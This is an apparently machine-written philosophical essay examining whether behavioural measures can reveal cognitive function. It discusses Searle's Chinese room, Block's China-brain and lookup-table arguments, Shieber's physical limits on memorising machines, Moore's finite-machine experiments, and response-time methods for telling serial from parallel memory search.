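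Kim argues that the Chinese room is persuasive because it resembles the AI of 1980, which used fixed, handwritten rules for symbols related to one another only by the rulebook. Modern systems learn, and their internal representations often reflect the subject matter. For example, a model trained only on lists of legal Othello moves developed an internal representation of the board. Searle could answer that his argument covers every program, and Kim accepts that its formal structure may survive. But the judgement that nothing in the room understands Chinese relies heavily on the image of a man with a rulebook, which fits few of the systems people now apply it to.

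If the man lacks representations that reflect the subject matter, then Searle has found a gap in a purely behavioural φ, and an internal-role functionalist would agree. If he lacks the connection that makes a word stand for hamburgers, the gap also concerns cognition, because a plan has to be about something, though suitable links to the world might fill it. If he lacks the *feeling* of understanding, the argument counts only against a measure of experience. Searle later moved towards this last reading. In 2010 he said the argument's conclusion concerned consciousness as well as intentionality, the property of being about something.

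### A nation in place of a brain

Block raised the question of experience in *Troubles with Functionalism*, two years before Searle's article. Block first imagines a body that looks human but has a crowd of little men in its head. Signals from the sense organs turn on lights, and buttons control the muscles. A card on the wall shows the system's current state. Each man has one simple job, such as waiting until the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on, then pressing button 191 and changing the card to "M". Together, the men carry out every line of a machine table that describes you, much as the parity machine carries out its two-state table.

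In the larger version, the government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and one of these jobs. Satellites display the current state, and the whole population controls an artificial body for an hour. For that hour, the nation has your functional organisation, because the table specifies what it would do with any input, including inputs it never receives. Unlike the lookup-table machine, it can match you in its inner states as well as in its behaviour. Yet it is hard to believe that the nation as a whole has a toothache. If it doesn't, then having a toothache is not the same as being in the corresponding functional state. Block calls this the absent qualia argument.

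Some people object that the nation would be too slow to have a mind, but Block replies that creatures could be intelligent even if we could follow their conversations only in time-lapse films. Others object that the nation's parts have minds of their own. Block replies with an example in which tiny people fly spaceships about the size of electrons and protons, and imitate those particles so well that the result behaves like ordinary matter. A person who ate food made of this matter would, after a few years, consist mostly of tiny people in spaceships, and would surely still feel pain. That person's brain would still work in the usual way, whereas the nation has nothing like a brain's physiology. Block thinks this difference partly explains our doubts that the nation has a mind, and makes them reasonable.

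Block uses the example of the nation to argue that every version of functionalism either attributes minds to things that have none, which he calls *liberalism*, or denies minds to things that have them, which he calls *chauvinism*. Functionalists had accused behaviourists of liberalism and those who identify pain with a brain state of chauvinism. A functionalist who takes the defining causal roles from common sense has to accept that the nation has a mind. A functionalist who takes them from scientific psychology can require more inner detail, which the nation might lack. But if that detail comes from human psychology, the theory also excludes any intelligent creature whose mind works differently.

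Some functionalists, including Dennett, accept that the nation would have a mind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil says that an even larger crowd simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would certainly know Chinese, and that we cannot say it isn't conscious. Cole tries to weaken the contrary intuition by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that they produced a further mind that understood English by squirting chemicals at one another. They would be wrong, and we might be wrong about the nation for the same reason. The philosopher Andy Clark takes a middle course, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He allows that experience may be absent when the functional units are large, but thinks functionalists can avoid the problem with a more fine-grained description.

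Block admits that a lump of grey tissue seems no more promising as a source of experience than a crowd of little men. He replies that each of us knows brains can produce experience, because we have brains and experience, but we don't know this about nations. Nor could we infer the nation's pain from its screams and winces, because its designers built it to copy ours. This is a good reason to doubt that the nation feels anything. A functionalist who accepts that the nation has a mind must believe something very odd, but we don't know that it is false.

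The case is much weaker when the function is planning. To plan a journey, the nation would have to go through states that represent routes and times and that affect one another as yours do. Saying that it plans seems much less strange than saying that its tooth hurts. Block's later work helps explain why. In January 2026 he told Carroll, the physicist who hosts the podcast *Mindscape*, that he distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for deciding, problem-solving and reporting. He thinks machines might have access consciousness without any experience.

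So the nation example counts against a measure of experience, which Zhao does not claim to provide. The philosopher Terry Horgan holds that thoughts can be about things only by virtue of states with a felt character. If he is right, the example also counts against a measure of planning. Anyone who accepts his view should reject φ for every cognitive function that involves representation.

### Living tissue

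In a 2025 article, "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", Block develops the doubt about experience in a more biological direction. He distinguishes the computational roles in a brain from the "subcomputational" mechanisms that fill them. An AND gate, for example, gives an output only when both its inputs are on. Klatzmann and Doerig point out in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) that an engineer can build one from wires or water pipes. The two gates perform the same computation by different physical means, and Block takes seriously the possibility that such differences matter for experience.

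One could object that the mechanisms are just more computations at a lower level. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block grants that this is debatable, but replies that if we keep going down, we eventually reach something that isn't computational. Carroll describes Block as open to the idea that chemical reactions other than our own could support experience if they did the same sort of physiological work.

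In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His case depends partly on how hard it is to separate what a brain does from what it is. Some of a neuron's electrical spikes seem to protect it from a build-up of damaging molecules, so its signalling depends partly on its metabolism. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, spreads freely through cell membranes, and a silicon replacement for a neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places.

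Seth uses these facts against a well-known argument for conscious machines. In that argument, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems strange that their experience should fade, so perhaps silicon can support experience. Seth replies that real chips would not respond exactly as neurons do. The person's brain and behaviour would therefore change, and we would have no reason to expect their experience to stay the same.

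This is a fair criticism of the replacement argument, but it shows only that a full functional match is hard to achieve, not that such a match would leave something out. A keynote abstract for ESPP (2026), a philosophy and psychology conference, defends a version of the biological view on which roles and the materials that fill them are inseparable in living, conscious beings. If that is right, the biological view predicts that no machine without those materials will ever fully match a conscious being's functions, so it gives us no example of a full match without a mind.

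Klatzmann and Doerig's reply relies on the same distinction. If living tissue processes information in ways that no machine can, then it matters because of what it does, and a functionalist can agree. Seth himself describes a form of functionalism on which the relevant functions are not computations. Alternatively, living tissue might matter even though it adds no information processing. A chip could then replace part of a patient's brain without changing anything the patient says or does. Klatzmann and Doerig admit that the patient's experience could still have gone, but they object that science could never find evidence of this. That is a serious problem for a scientific theory, but it does not prove the theory false.

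Seth explicitly distinguishes intelligence from experience. He takes intelligence, including reasoning and goal-directed planning, to be broadly about what a system can do. On his view, a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may be real intelligence, whereas a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. He adds that some biological forms of intelligence might be impossible to simulate well enough. A machine that lacked one of these would presumably perform worse at something, and a wide enough set of behavioural tests could reveal it. On Seth's account, then, the biological objection applies to measures of experience but does little to undermine a behavioural measure of planning.

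### Functions that depend on history

Two systems can also match in every present respect and differ in their pasts. Block imagines a newly created, cell-for-cell duplicate of someone who had a bar mitzvah. The duplicate may describe the ceremony in detail but doesn't remember it, because it never had a bar mitzvah. Block concludes that functionalism can apply only to mental states that depend on what is within the person. This restriction matters little for measuring cognitive function. The duplicate can store and recall information as well as the original, so it has the capacity to remember, even though its apparent memories of childhood are false.

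The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that functions depend on history, as in the account that the heart's function is to pump because of past selection. She calls these "proper functions". The eyeblink reflex has the proper function of keeping objects out of the eye, regardless of what the animal wants or what the reflex can do now. So two systems with the same structure and behaviour can have different functions, or one can have a function while the other has none. Pelczar's lone person, assembled by chance, has a heart that pumps blood, but pumping is not its proper function, because there were no ancestral hearts whose success at pumping explains why it exists. If planning and believing also depend on proper functions, this person neither plans nor believes.

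The obvious reply is that Millikan and Zhao use "function" in different senses. Zhao intends φ to measure a capacity, and the chance-made person could get to the airport on time as well as anyone. If someone says the person's origin stops this from being planning, we can call it something else and measure that. Millikan's account concerns cognition more than experience, but it counts against φ only if someone treats φ as a measure of proper function. Even then, many AI systems might pass, since engineers keep and copy the programs that plan well.

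Millikan also argues that history matters even to describing behaviour. When a laboratory rat presses a bar, it also casts a shadow, makes the experimenter smile and releases a food pellet whose rattle alerts the rat next door. A psychologist has to decide which of these effects belong to the behaviour that needs explaining, and Millikan thinks this depends on how such animals have normally related to their environment. Anyone who designs a test of planning faces a similar choice, and would count reaching the airport on time but not wearing out the keyboard. But the designer can take the relevant effects from human planning, which has a long history, and then test for them in a system that has none. So history might help determine what φ should measure even if not every planner needs a history.

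A system's history matters more when the system does badly. A low score for planning could come from a damaged planner or from a system that never had planning as a function, and the two might behave identically. Only the damaged planner is malfunctioning, and we need to know something about a system's history to tell which of the two it is.

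## Whether it matters that the lookup-table machine could never be built

The lookup-table machine is as imaginary as a person assembled by chance or a nation organised like a brain, and people have calculated how far it is from being possible. Writing online as NedBlock (2010), Block agreed that the machine is impossible but called this "OK because the point is a conceptual one". A constitutive claim has to hold in every possible universe, not just ours.

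Pruss (2024) argues in the same way, with a machine that answers exactly as an imagined Alice would. As long as there is a fact about what Alice would say at each point in a conversation, a finite table of those facts is possible, even if nobody knows them and the memory needed to store them would be larger than the universe.

A behaviourist could argue that a law of nature links the capacity for sensible replies to intelligence, and that a machine that could never be built can't break that law. Block replies that it would have to be a law of human psychology, whereas the obstacles to building the machine come from physics, such as limits on how much information fits into a given space and how fast a signal can cross it. If physics were different, people might think exactly as they do now in a world that also contained the lookup-table machine.

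The machine's impossibility therefore does not protect the constitutive claim, but it could still protect the evidential claim, because good evidence only has to be reliable about things that actually exist. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes a passage in which Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing needed nothing stronger. They read him as claiming only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his game thinks.

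### How fast the table grows

A table for k exchanges, with n possible remarks at each turn, needs roughly nᵏ replies, so its size depends on what values of n and k are realistic.

Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences. A list of whole conversations then has (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. In the tree version, half of the 100 sentences are the machine's own and add no branches, which leaves (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰. This saving makes no practical difference, because the observable universe contains very roughly 10⁸⁰ particles and the tree exceeds that number at the interrogator's sixth remark.

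McDermott allows longer remarks, of up to 500 characters, built mostly from the 10,000 commonest words. He estimates that an interrogator could then open the conversation in about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ ways. For comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a Planck length being around 10⁻³⁵ metres. The replies to the opening remark alone would not fit, even with one in every such cube. Fifty exchanges need about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ entries. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which is a slip, though hardly one that affects the argument.)

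The replies also need timings. Block's Aunt Bertha, whom the programmers are imitating, would presumably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so answering both at the same speed would reveal that the replies came from a machine.

One could object that a fair test has no fixed length, so no finite table could cover it. Block replies that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

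### The longest test a table could pass

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, asked how long a memorising machine could sustain a conversation if it had all the storage that physics allows. He assumed one bit of storage per cubic Planck length, which he calls a gross overestimate. He also assumed that people speak at 200 words a minute, with five characters to a word and one bit of information per character. Speech then carries about 16.7 bits a second, so there are about 2 to the power 16.7t possible conversations lasting t seconds.

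A sphere nearly 14 billion light-years across would hold about 2⁶¹⁰ bits. Dividing 610 by 16.7 gives a test of 36.6 seconds.

Most of that memory would be useless because a signal from the far side would take billions of years to arrive. If the machine has to fetch its reply before the test ends, its memory can extend no further than light travels in that time, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. Shieber also worked out several less generous cases.

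| Memory available | Longest test |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring signal delay | 36.6 seconds |
| Only what a signal can reach during the test | about 27 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| Signal delay included, and capacity set by surface area instead of volume | about 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

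These limits are stable because each extra second multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. If the universe were ten times older, the 36.6 seconds would become 37.2.

The formula also favours the machine by allowing only one bit for each possible conversation, although a reply needs many. On the other hand, the machine's own speech adds no branches, so if it talks for half the time, the test could last about a minute. That is still much less than the five minutes of questioning in Turing's prediction about future machines.

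Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is no objection to the Turing test as a sufficient condition for intelligence. (A blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…*, gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits only the mile-radius machine.) Shieber's conclusion is fair if the test only has to work in our universe. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the whole table could fit inside a head. Shieber replied that the surface-area limit, which comes from work on quantum gravity, holds however finely matter divides. But even if Shieber is right about the physics, Block can still argue that the machine is logically possible.

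### The Turing test as an interactive proof

A judge can't conclude much from a limit on memory alone, because the judge hears only one conversation, and even a device with little memory could have stored that one. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains how a judge can get from a few conversations to a conclusion about all the others.

In an interactive proof, one party convinces another of something by answering random questions. Suppose Peter claims that two huge networks have different patterns of connections, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one at random, scrambles it so that only its pattern of connections survives, and asks Peter which one it was. He can tell if the patterns differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Victoria can make the chance of error as small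 as she likes by repeating the test, though she never gets a logical proof.

Shieber applies similar reasoning to conversation. A machine counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. A judge draws k sequences at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. A machine without the general capacity then passes with a probability below e^(−k/16), where e is about 2.718. That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences, 1 in 140 million for 300 (Shieber prints a smaller figure, which doesn't follow from the formula), and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

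A machine that passes the test can almost certainly handle more than half of all possible sequences, including those nobody tried. If the sequences are long enough, no physical memory could hold even half of them, so the machine can't be relying on a table. In 2007 Shieber put the universe's storage capacity at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, so sequences of about 140 words are long enough. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, 800 words would be enough.

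Strictly, the formula gives the chance that a machine without the capacity would pass. To work out the chance that a machine lacks the capacity given that it passed, the judge also needs to estimate how common machines without the capacity are, though with odds like these almost any honest estimate is good enough.

The judge must check that the answers come from the machine, because a six-line program with almost no memory can pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other. Block's chess player Jones does the same with two grandmasters, playing each one's moves against the other.

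Shieber acknowledges that the argument from passing the test to intelligence needs a further premise, that anything with a general capacity for sensible conversation is intelligent if it manages without exponentially growing storage. He shows only that Block's machine is not a counterexample to this premise. One of Block's other candidate counterexamples is a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and makes a robot move as you would. It can use the same equations however long it runs, so it doesn't need an ever-growing table. Block thinks the robot would behave as you do when you are doing philosophy, but would not be doing philosophy itself.

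It is much harder to be confident that this computer doesn't think than that the table doesn't. A simulation of every particle in your brain would include states that affect one another just as your brain states do, and an internal-role functionalist could well say that it thinks. Still, anyone who shares Block's doubts can accept all of Shieber's arithmetic and conclude only that the machine isn't using a table.

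### Filling in the table

Even with unlimited space, something has to produce the table's entries. In the usual version of the example, a team of people writes them, and McDermott thinks this ruins the example.

If an actor secretly typed the machine's replies, that would obviously be cheating. If a vast crowd of actors instead each recorded a reply to one possible next remark, so that the right recording was ready when the judge spoke, the judge would still be talking to actors, with a slight delay. The actors could also work two or three remarks ahead, or a whole hour. McDermott sees no point at which the delay becomes so long that the judge is no longer talking to them, so he disqualifies any table that people wrote in this way. This is hardly a problem for Block, who also says that the intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers.

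McDermott proposes another way to make the table. He assumes that a computer model of Aunt Bertha's thinking is possible, leaving aside whether the model would have experiences. The model repeatedly reads a remark, works out a reply and updates its memory. Compilers, which translate and speed up programs, often do some of a program's work in advance when its inputs are known. A compiler with unlimited resources could add a separate branch for every possible remark. Within each branch the remark is fixed, so the compiler can work out the reply and replace the model's reasoning with an instruction to print it. It can then do the same within each branch for the next remark. The test lasts only an hour, so the process eventually ends, leaving a gigantic list of "if" statements equivalent to the table.

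The program's behaviour stays the same at every step of its conversion into a lookup table. McDermott asks at which step it stops being intelligent and finds no plausible answer. He concludes that we can't dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent too, perhaps as an "optimized" mind with a very short life.

But to find the reply for a branch, the compiler has to run the model on that remark. If the model thinks, it does so during compilation, once for every branch, and the finished table only plays back the results. McDermott objected to the same thing when actors did the thinking. He calls the transformations "perfectly mindless", which may be true of the compiler's rules, but on his own assumption it is not true of the model they run. His challenge to name the step is not decisive either, because a long series of small changes can destroy something even if no single change does.

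He has a better reply to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's comparison with someone who finds square roots by looking them up. The comparison treats the small search routine as the person, but the claim is about the whole system, including the table. Nobody expects the part of a brain that retrieves a memory to understand that memory.

### Whether a wasteful mind is still a mind

Perhaps the table is unintelligent *because* it is so wasteful. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that an intelligent system's task is to prevent an "exponential explosion" in the number of possibilities it has to search. Dennett suggested to Block that behaviourists could add this condition to their definition, so that intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly while avoiding such an explosion.

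An example from Pelczar, with the arithmetic corrected, illustrates the threat. One procedure needs 2ⁱ steps for an input of i digits, and another needs only i². At one step per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), an input of 100 digits takes the first procedure about 40 billion years and the second 10 nanoseconds. The lookup-table machine's problem is more storage than time, because following a branch is quick once the tree exists, but its storage needs also grow exponentially.

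Block points out that Dennett concedes psychologism with his amendment, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds it unclear whether an intelligent system has to avoid the explosion or only put it off for long enough. The stricter version might exclude us, since human brains may only put it off, while the looser version might admit some variant of the table small enough for a test of reasonable length.

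Pelczar denies that efficiency has anything to do with having a mind. Warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to regulate their temperature, but they still regulate it. Pelczar also imagines a world where a brain like ours needs far more energy than it does here, but energy is so plentiful that this doesn't matter. The people in that world surely think. There could also be beings with exactly our abilities whose brains use less energy than ours, and they would be wrong to call us mindless for using more.

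These beings are also a problem for the proposal to measure intelligence by data compression, which Pelczar attributes to Jens Kipper. If their brains were leaner because they compressed information more, they would by that measure be more intelligent than we are, even though they would be no better at anything.

A limit on size makes more sense as a rule of evidence. McDermott reports that David Dowe and Alan Hájek wanted to require any program that takes the Turing test to compress its information about the world. A small program that does well on a very wide range of questions can't have stored all the answers, so it must be using regularities in the subject. A large program might use them too, but its score is weaker evidence that it does. Someone can accept this and still agree with Pelczar that a mind can be wasteful.

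### Tables small enough to build

Given physical limits, the complete table is no objection to the evidential claim, because nothing anyone could test will talk sensibly on any topic for an hour by looking up each reply. This also helps Zhao, who wouldn't need to require structural correspondence just to exclude Block's machine.

A machine with only a partial table might be possible to build. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of trees with tricks like ELIZA's. The machine would not need to be perfect to do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble during a long test. It could also stick to Basic English, which has 850 words.

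McDermott dismisses this. Suppose a judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks the machine for the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A programmer can merge these branches by storing the name and inserting it when needed. This is a sensible trick, but it barely reduces the size of the table. Shrinking the table much further would require methods for handling grammar, meaning and the flow of a conversation, which AI researchers were already trying to develop. As McDermott puts it, "one man's tricks are another man's trade". This seems right about an open-ended conversation. A hybrid small enough to build and good enough to pass would rely mostly on these general methods, so it would no longer be an obvious example of a machine without intelligence.

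Real tests are rarely that open-ended. If a test uses a fixed, published list of questions, the table needs only one stored answer for each. A table can cover a narrow function almost as easily. If every meeting request in a planning test has five features, each with ten possible values, there are 100,000 possible requests, and a phone could store an answer to all of them. A system could then get a high φ for planning from a complete table that is physically possible to build.

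Shieber's statistics don't exclude this, because his argument depends on the judge drawing questions from a space too large to memorise. If judges keep to a small pool of popular questions, a machine that has memorised 90 per cent of the pool will easily clear a pass mark of three-quarters. It does have a general capacity to answer questions from that pool, but it would be a mistake to assume that the capacity extends further. Shieber describes an extreme case, the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the machine's makers have prepared for. The transcript can look very convincing to anyone who doesn't know that the questions were limited in this way.

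Partial memorisation is a more serious worry for the evidential claim than the full lookup table, because it can happen and an ordinary score may not reveal it. It is less of a threat to the constitutive claim, because a partial table would fail on some possible inputs, even if no tester tries them.

A tester can make the gaps easier to find. If the right answer in the planning test also depended on the three previous requests, the number of cases would rise from 100,000 to 10²⁰. New questions also help, as long as they aren't old ones with the names changed. A question about this morning's news would expose a table written last year, but Block points out that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe couldn't answer it either.

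## What behaviour can reveal about inner workings

A tester who suspects that a system has stored its answers must judge how it works from those answers alone. Since the 1950s, mathematicians and psychologists have studied how much a system's answers can reveal about its inner workings, and some of their results are theorems.

### Finite machines and finite experiments

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and watch its lights but can't open it. The machine has a finite number of internal states, and its present state and inputs determine everything it does. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, another machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment.

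One example is Block's parity machine (machine A), which has two states and outputs "Odd" and "Even" alternately as it receives "1"s. Machine B has four states, T1 to T4, and moves to the next one with each input until it reaches T4, where it stays. It outputs "Odd" in T1, "Even" in T2, and "Odd" in both T3 and T4.

| Input number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | Odd | Even | Odd | Even | Odd |
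| Machine B | Odd | Even | Odd | Odd | Odd |

A tester who stops after three inputs can't tell A from B. A fourth input would separate them, but a five-state machine built on the same plan would pass the fourth and fail at the fifth. Even after a hundred inputs, the tester could still have a 101-state machine that will fail on the next one.

The proof requires the freedom to add states. If the tester knows that the machine has at most two states, three inputs are enough to show that it will alternate for ever. A machine that outputs "Odd" and then "Even" must have changed state, and if it outputs "Odd" next, it must have changed back. More generally, if two machines have at most n states each and behave differently, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. With two buttons, a tester who can restart the machine has 2^(2n − 1) sequences to try, which is 524,288 for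 a machine of up to ten states and about 550 billion for one of up to twenty.

The lookup-table machine has a state for every position in its tree of conversations, so Shieber's limit on physical memory works as a limit on the number of states. The judge needs this fact about what could be inside the machine, because a transcript alone could not rule out a lookup table.

What a tester can learn also depends on whether the machine can be restarted. Moore described a machine with four states and two buttons. One button distinguishes the first state from the second but sends the first and third to the same state. The other distinguishes the first from the third but sends the first and second to the same state. Nobody can find out which state a single machine started in, because pressing either button destroys information that the other would have revealed. With two copies in the same state,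 the tester could press a different button on each. Psychologists face a similar difficulty, because asking someone to recall a list affects how well that person recalls it later, and there is no second copy of the person to test.

Longer tests and spare copies can reveal an internal difference only if it affects behaviour. Machine C cycles through four states, outputting "Odd", "Even", "Odd", "Even". Its output always matches that of machine A, which cycles through only two states. C also satisfies Block's definition of the parity machine, if P is the property of being in its first or third state and Q is the property of being in its second or fourth. So two systems can differ internally without differing in their behaviour or in which function they realise.

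### The same behaviour from another representation

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about whether people imagine an object using something like a picture or something more like a list of statements. John Anderson argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour alone couldn't settle the matter. A representation predicts nothing until a theorist specifies the processes that operate on it, and a theorist who changes the representation can change the processes to keep the same predictions.

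His argument amounts to a recipe. Suppose a theory says that people encode what they see by a process E, transform the result by a process T, and produce a response by a process D. Let f be a translation of the theory's representations into some other format, which keeps different things different so that f⁻¹ can translate back. The rival theory encodes with E and then f. It transforms by translating back, applying T and translating forward again. It responds by translating back and applying D. Reading from right to left, the translations cancel:

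(D f⁻¹)(f T f⁻¹)(f E) = D T E

Two calculators can multiply powers of two in different ways. To multiply 8 by 4, one stores the numbers themselves and multiplies them to get 32. The other stores their base-two logarithms, 3 and 2, adds them to get 5, and displays the value of 2⁵, which is also 32. Nobody can tell from the answers which format a calculator uses.

The recipe works only if f loses no information. If the list of statements omitted the colour of an imagined chair but people could report it, the list theory would be wrong. Behaviour can therefore show which distinctions a representation has to contain, even though it does not determine the format.

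Zenon Pylyshyn, who opposed the picture theory, and Frederick Hayes-Roth both replied to Anderson in 1979. Pylyshyn objected that matching someone's responses is only a weak kind of equivalence. He argued that a good theory should also describe the steps the person goes through, and that differences in time and effort between problems give evidence about those steps. Hayes-Roth questioned whether a mimic could do all the extra translation without becoming much more complicated than the original.

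The second calculator shows why these complaints have some force. It could get 5 from 3 and 2 by adding them, or it could follow Anderson's recipe by recovering 8 and 4, multiplying them and taking the logarithm of the result. Both procedures compute the same function, but they would take different amounts of time, and a calculator that followed the recipe would still be multiplying. A list theory that follows the recipe would likewise have to rebuild the picture each time and operate on that, so it is hardly a theory without pictures.

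Anderson had considered timing, and argued that a theorist could match it too if the translation was quick enough. He accepted that simplicity, efficiency and eventually physiology might favour one theory over another. His argument seems right about a representation considered apart from its processes, but much less convincing about complete theories that specify in advance how long each process takes.

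### Searching a short list in memory

Saul Sternberg had already used timing this way in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966). He showed people between one and six digits, one at a time. After a pause he showed a test digit, and they pulled one of two levers to say whether it had been in the list. They made very few mistakes, so accuracy revealed almost nothing. But each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time.

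This suggests a serial search, which compares the test digit with one remembered digit after another. We might expect the search to stop at a match. With a list of six, it would then take three and a half comparisons on average to reach a "yes" and six to reach a "no", so as lists get longer, "yes" times should rise only half as steeply as "no" times. Sternberg found that they rose equally steeply. He concluded that people check the whole list even after finding the digit, which they would be unlikely to guess from introspection.

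He also had a reason to reject a parallel search, in which all the comparisons run at once. If the comparisons don't slow one another down, the search takes as long as the slowest one. Each added item makes a very slow comparison more likely, but by less than the item before it. The figures below assume exponentially distributed times, meaning that a comparison is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has been running.

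| Digits in the list | Serial search | Parallel, full speed | Parallel, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 57 ms | 76 ms |
| 3 | 114 ms | 70 ms | 114 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 93 ms | 228 ms |

From the early 1970s, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed that some parallel searches produce the same pattern of response times as a serial search. Suppose three comparisons share a fixed capacity, so that each runs at a third of full speed. The first to finish takes 38 milliseconds on average. The remaining two then split the full capacity, and the next finishes after another 38 milliseconds on average, and so on. Both the averages and the full distribution of times match those of a serial search, so repeating Sternberg's experiment could not distinguish the two, however many people took part.

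The designs that Townsend and colleagues developed might. In these, the experimenter varies the difficulty of each comparison separately. Suppose the list has two items, a fast comparison takes 40 milliseconds and a slow one 60, and the person has to finish both before answering. The contrast in the last column is the time with both slow, plus the time with both fast, minus twice the time with only one slow.

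| Type of search | Both fast | One slow | Both slow | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 80 | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| Parallel, full speed | 40 | 60 | 60 | −20 |
| Parallel, half speed throughout | 80 | 120 | 120 | −40 |
| Parallel, released capacity passed on | 80 | 100 | 120 | 0 |

In a serial search, the two delays add up. In an ordinary parallel search, the second delay adds no time because the person is already waiting for the first. Limited capacity alone doesn't remove this difference, as the third row shows. But a parallel search that reassigns capacity as soon as one comparison finishes still gives the serial result, because all the capacity is always in use and the total work is the same.

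That case violates the method's assumption that slowing one comparison does not affect how long the other takes. Another change to the task can reveal the violation. If both items match and the person may answer as soon as either comparison finishes, a serial search takes 40, 50 and 60 milliseconds on average, and the contrast is again 0. The search that shares its capacity takes 80, 80 and 120 milliseconds, for a contrast of +40.

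Actual response times vary from trial to trial, so in 1995 Townsend and Georgie Nozawa extended the method from averages to whole distributions. In 2004 Townsend and Mario Fifić applied it to memory search, varying how closely the test items resembled the remembered ones. Some people appeared to search serially and others in parallel, and the results differed somewhat with how long people had to wait for the test item. The parallel results are probably more reliable, because a parallel search that shared capacity perfectly could also produce the serial pattern when people have to complete both comparisons.

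For nearly forty years, a question about inner workings seemed impossible to answer from behaviour only because one particular task couldn't answer it. Anyone who claims that two mechanisms are behaviourally indistinguishable needs to specify which tests the claim covers.

### Tests aimed at a particular process

In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard (2024) proposes using psychological experiments in this way on AI systems. He focuses on a demanding kind of communication, in which people recognise what others openly intend to get across. For example, when Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party and Pauline answers that Joe forgot his wallet, Adrien works out that there is no beer, although she hasn't said so.

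The method starts from the best available theory of which mental capacities such communication requires, such as attributing beliefs to others. Researchers then find or design experiments that detect those capacities and run them on an AI system. Human-like results count as evidence that the system can communicate. In the false belief task, for example, Sally puts her sweets in a box, and someone moves them to a basket while she is away. A system that can track her beliefs should say that she will look in the box.

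One attraction of behavioural tests is that nobody has to understand the system's internal workings first. Bonard argues that we can't tell what a model has learned from its original training goal. A network trained only to complete text might have learned to infer what writers intend because that helps it complete their sentences, and we can't rule this out from its learning algorithm.

A system may pass a behavioural test by using a shortcut. An image classifier that has learned to look for grass can appear to recognise cows, but it fails on a cow at the beach. The language model BERT did about as well as people on a standard test of language understanding, but researchers found that it was relying on telltale keywords, and it did very badly when they changed the wording. The next test may reveal such a shortcut, just as it may reveal Moore's machine B. Bonard recommends test material that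 differs systematically from the training material.

Block's lookup-table machine needs a different answer, because it has no wrong outputs for a new test to find. Bonard discusses a version of it, a robot that looks up whatever a woman called Val would say. He replies that tests should target the finer-grained mechanisms between the sounds that go in and the words that come out. He counts as behaviour not only speech and movement but also response times, the effects of brain lesions and the activity of the brain or artificial network itself.

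Response times are behaviour in the ordinary sense, but a complete table could include a delay for each reply. Block's imaginary programmers would need to include these delays to imitate Aunt Bertha. Lesions and recordings could expose the robot, but only by examining its insides, and someone who says that matching behaviour is enough for having a function doesn't count that as behaviour. Bonard's method is a good way to test a theory about inner processes, but his reply to Block works only because the method lets the tester look at some of those processes directly.

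### Two networks with the same outputs

In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (November 2026), He, Wu and colleagues studied exactly how much looking inside a network can add to behavioural evidence. They built two small networks that give the same outputs by different means, then calculated what it would take to tell them apart.

The recurrent network has four units, each of which is on or off and takes input from the other three. A unit should turn on when an odd number of those three are on, and the four units follow this rule 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The feed-forward network is a chain whose first unit is on or off with equal probability. Each later unit copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7 per cent of the time. The experimenter sets the first unit and, two steps later, reads the output from the first unit of the recurrent network or the third unit of the chain.

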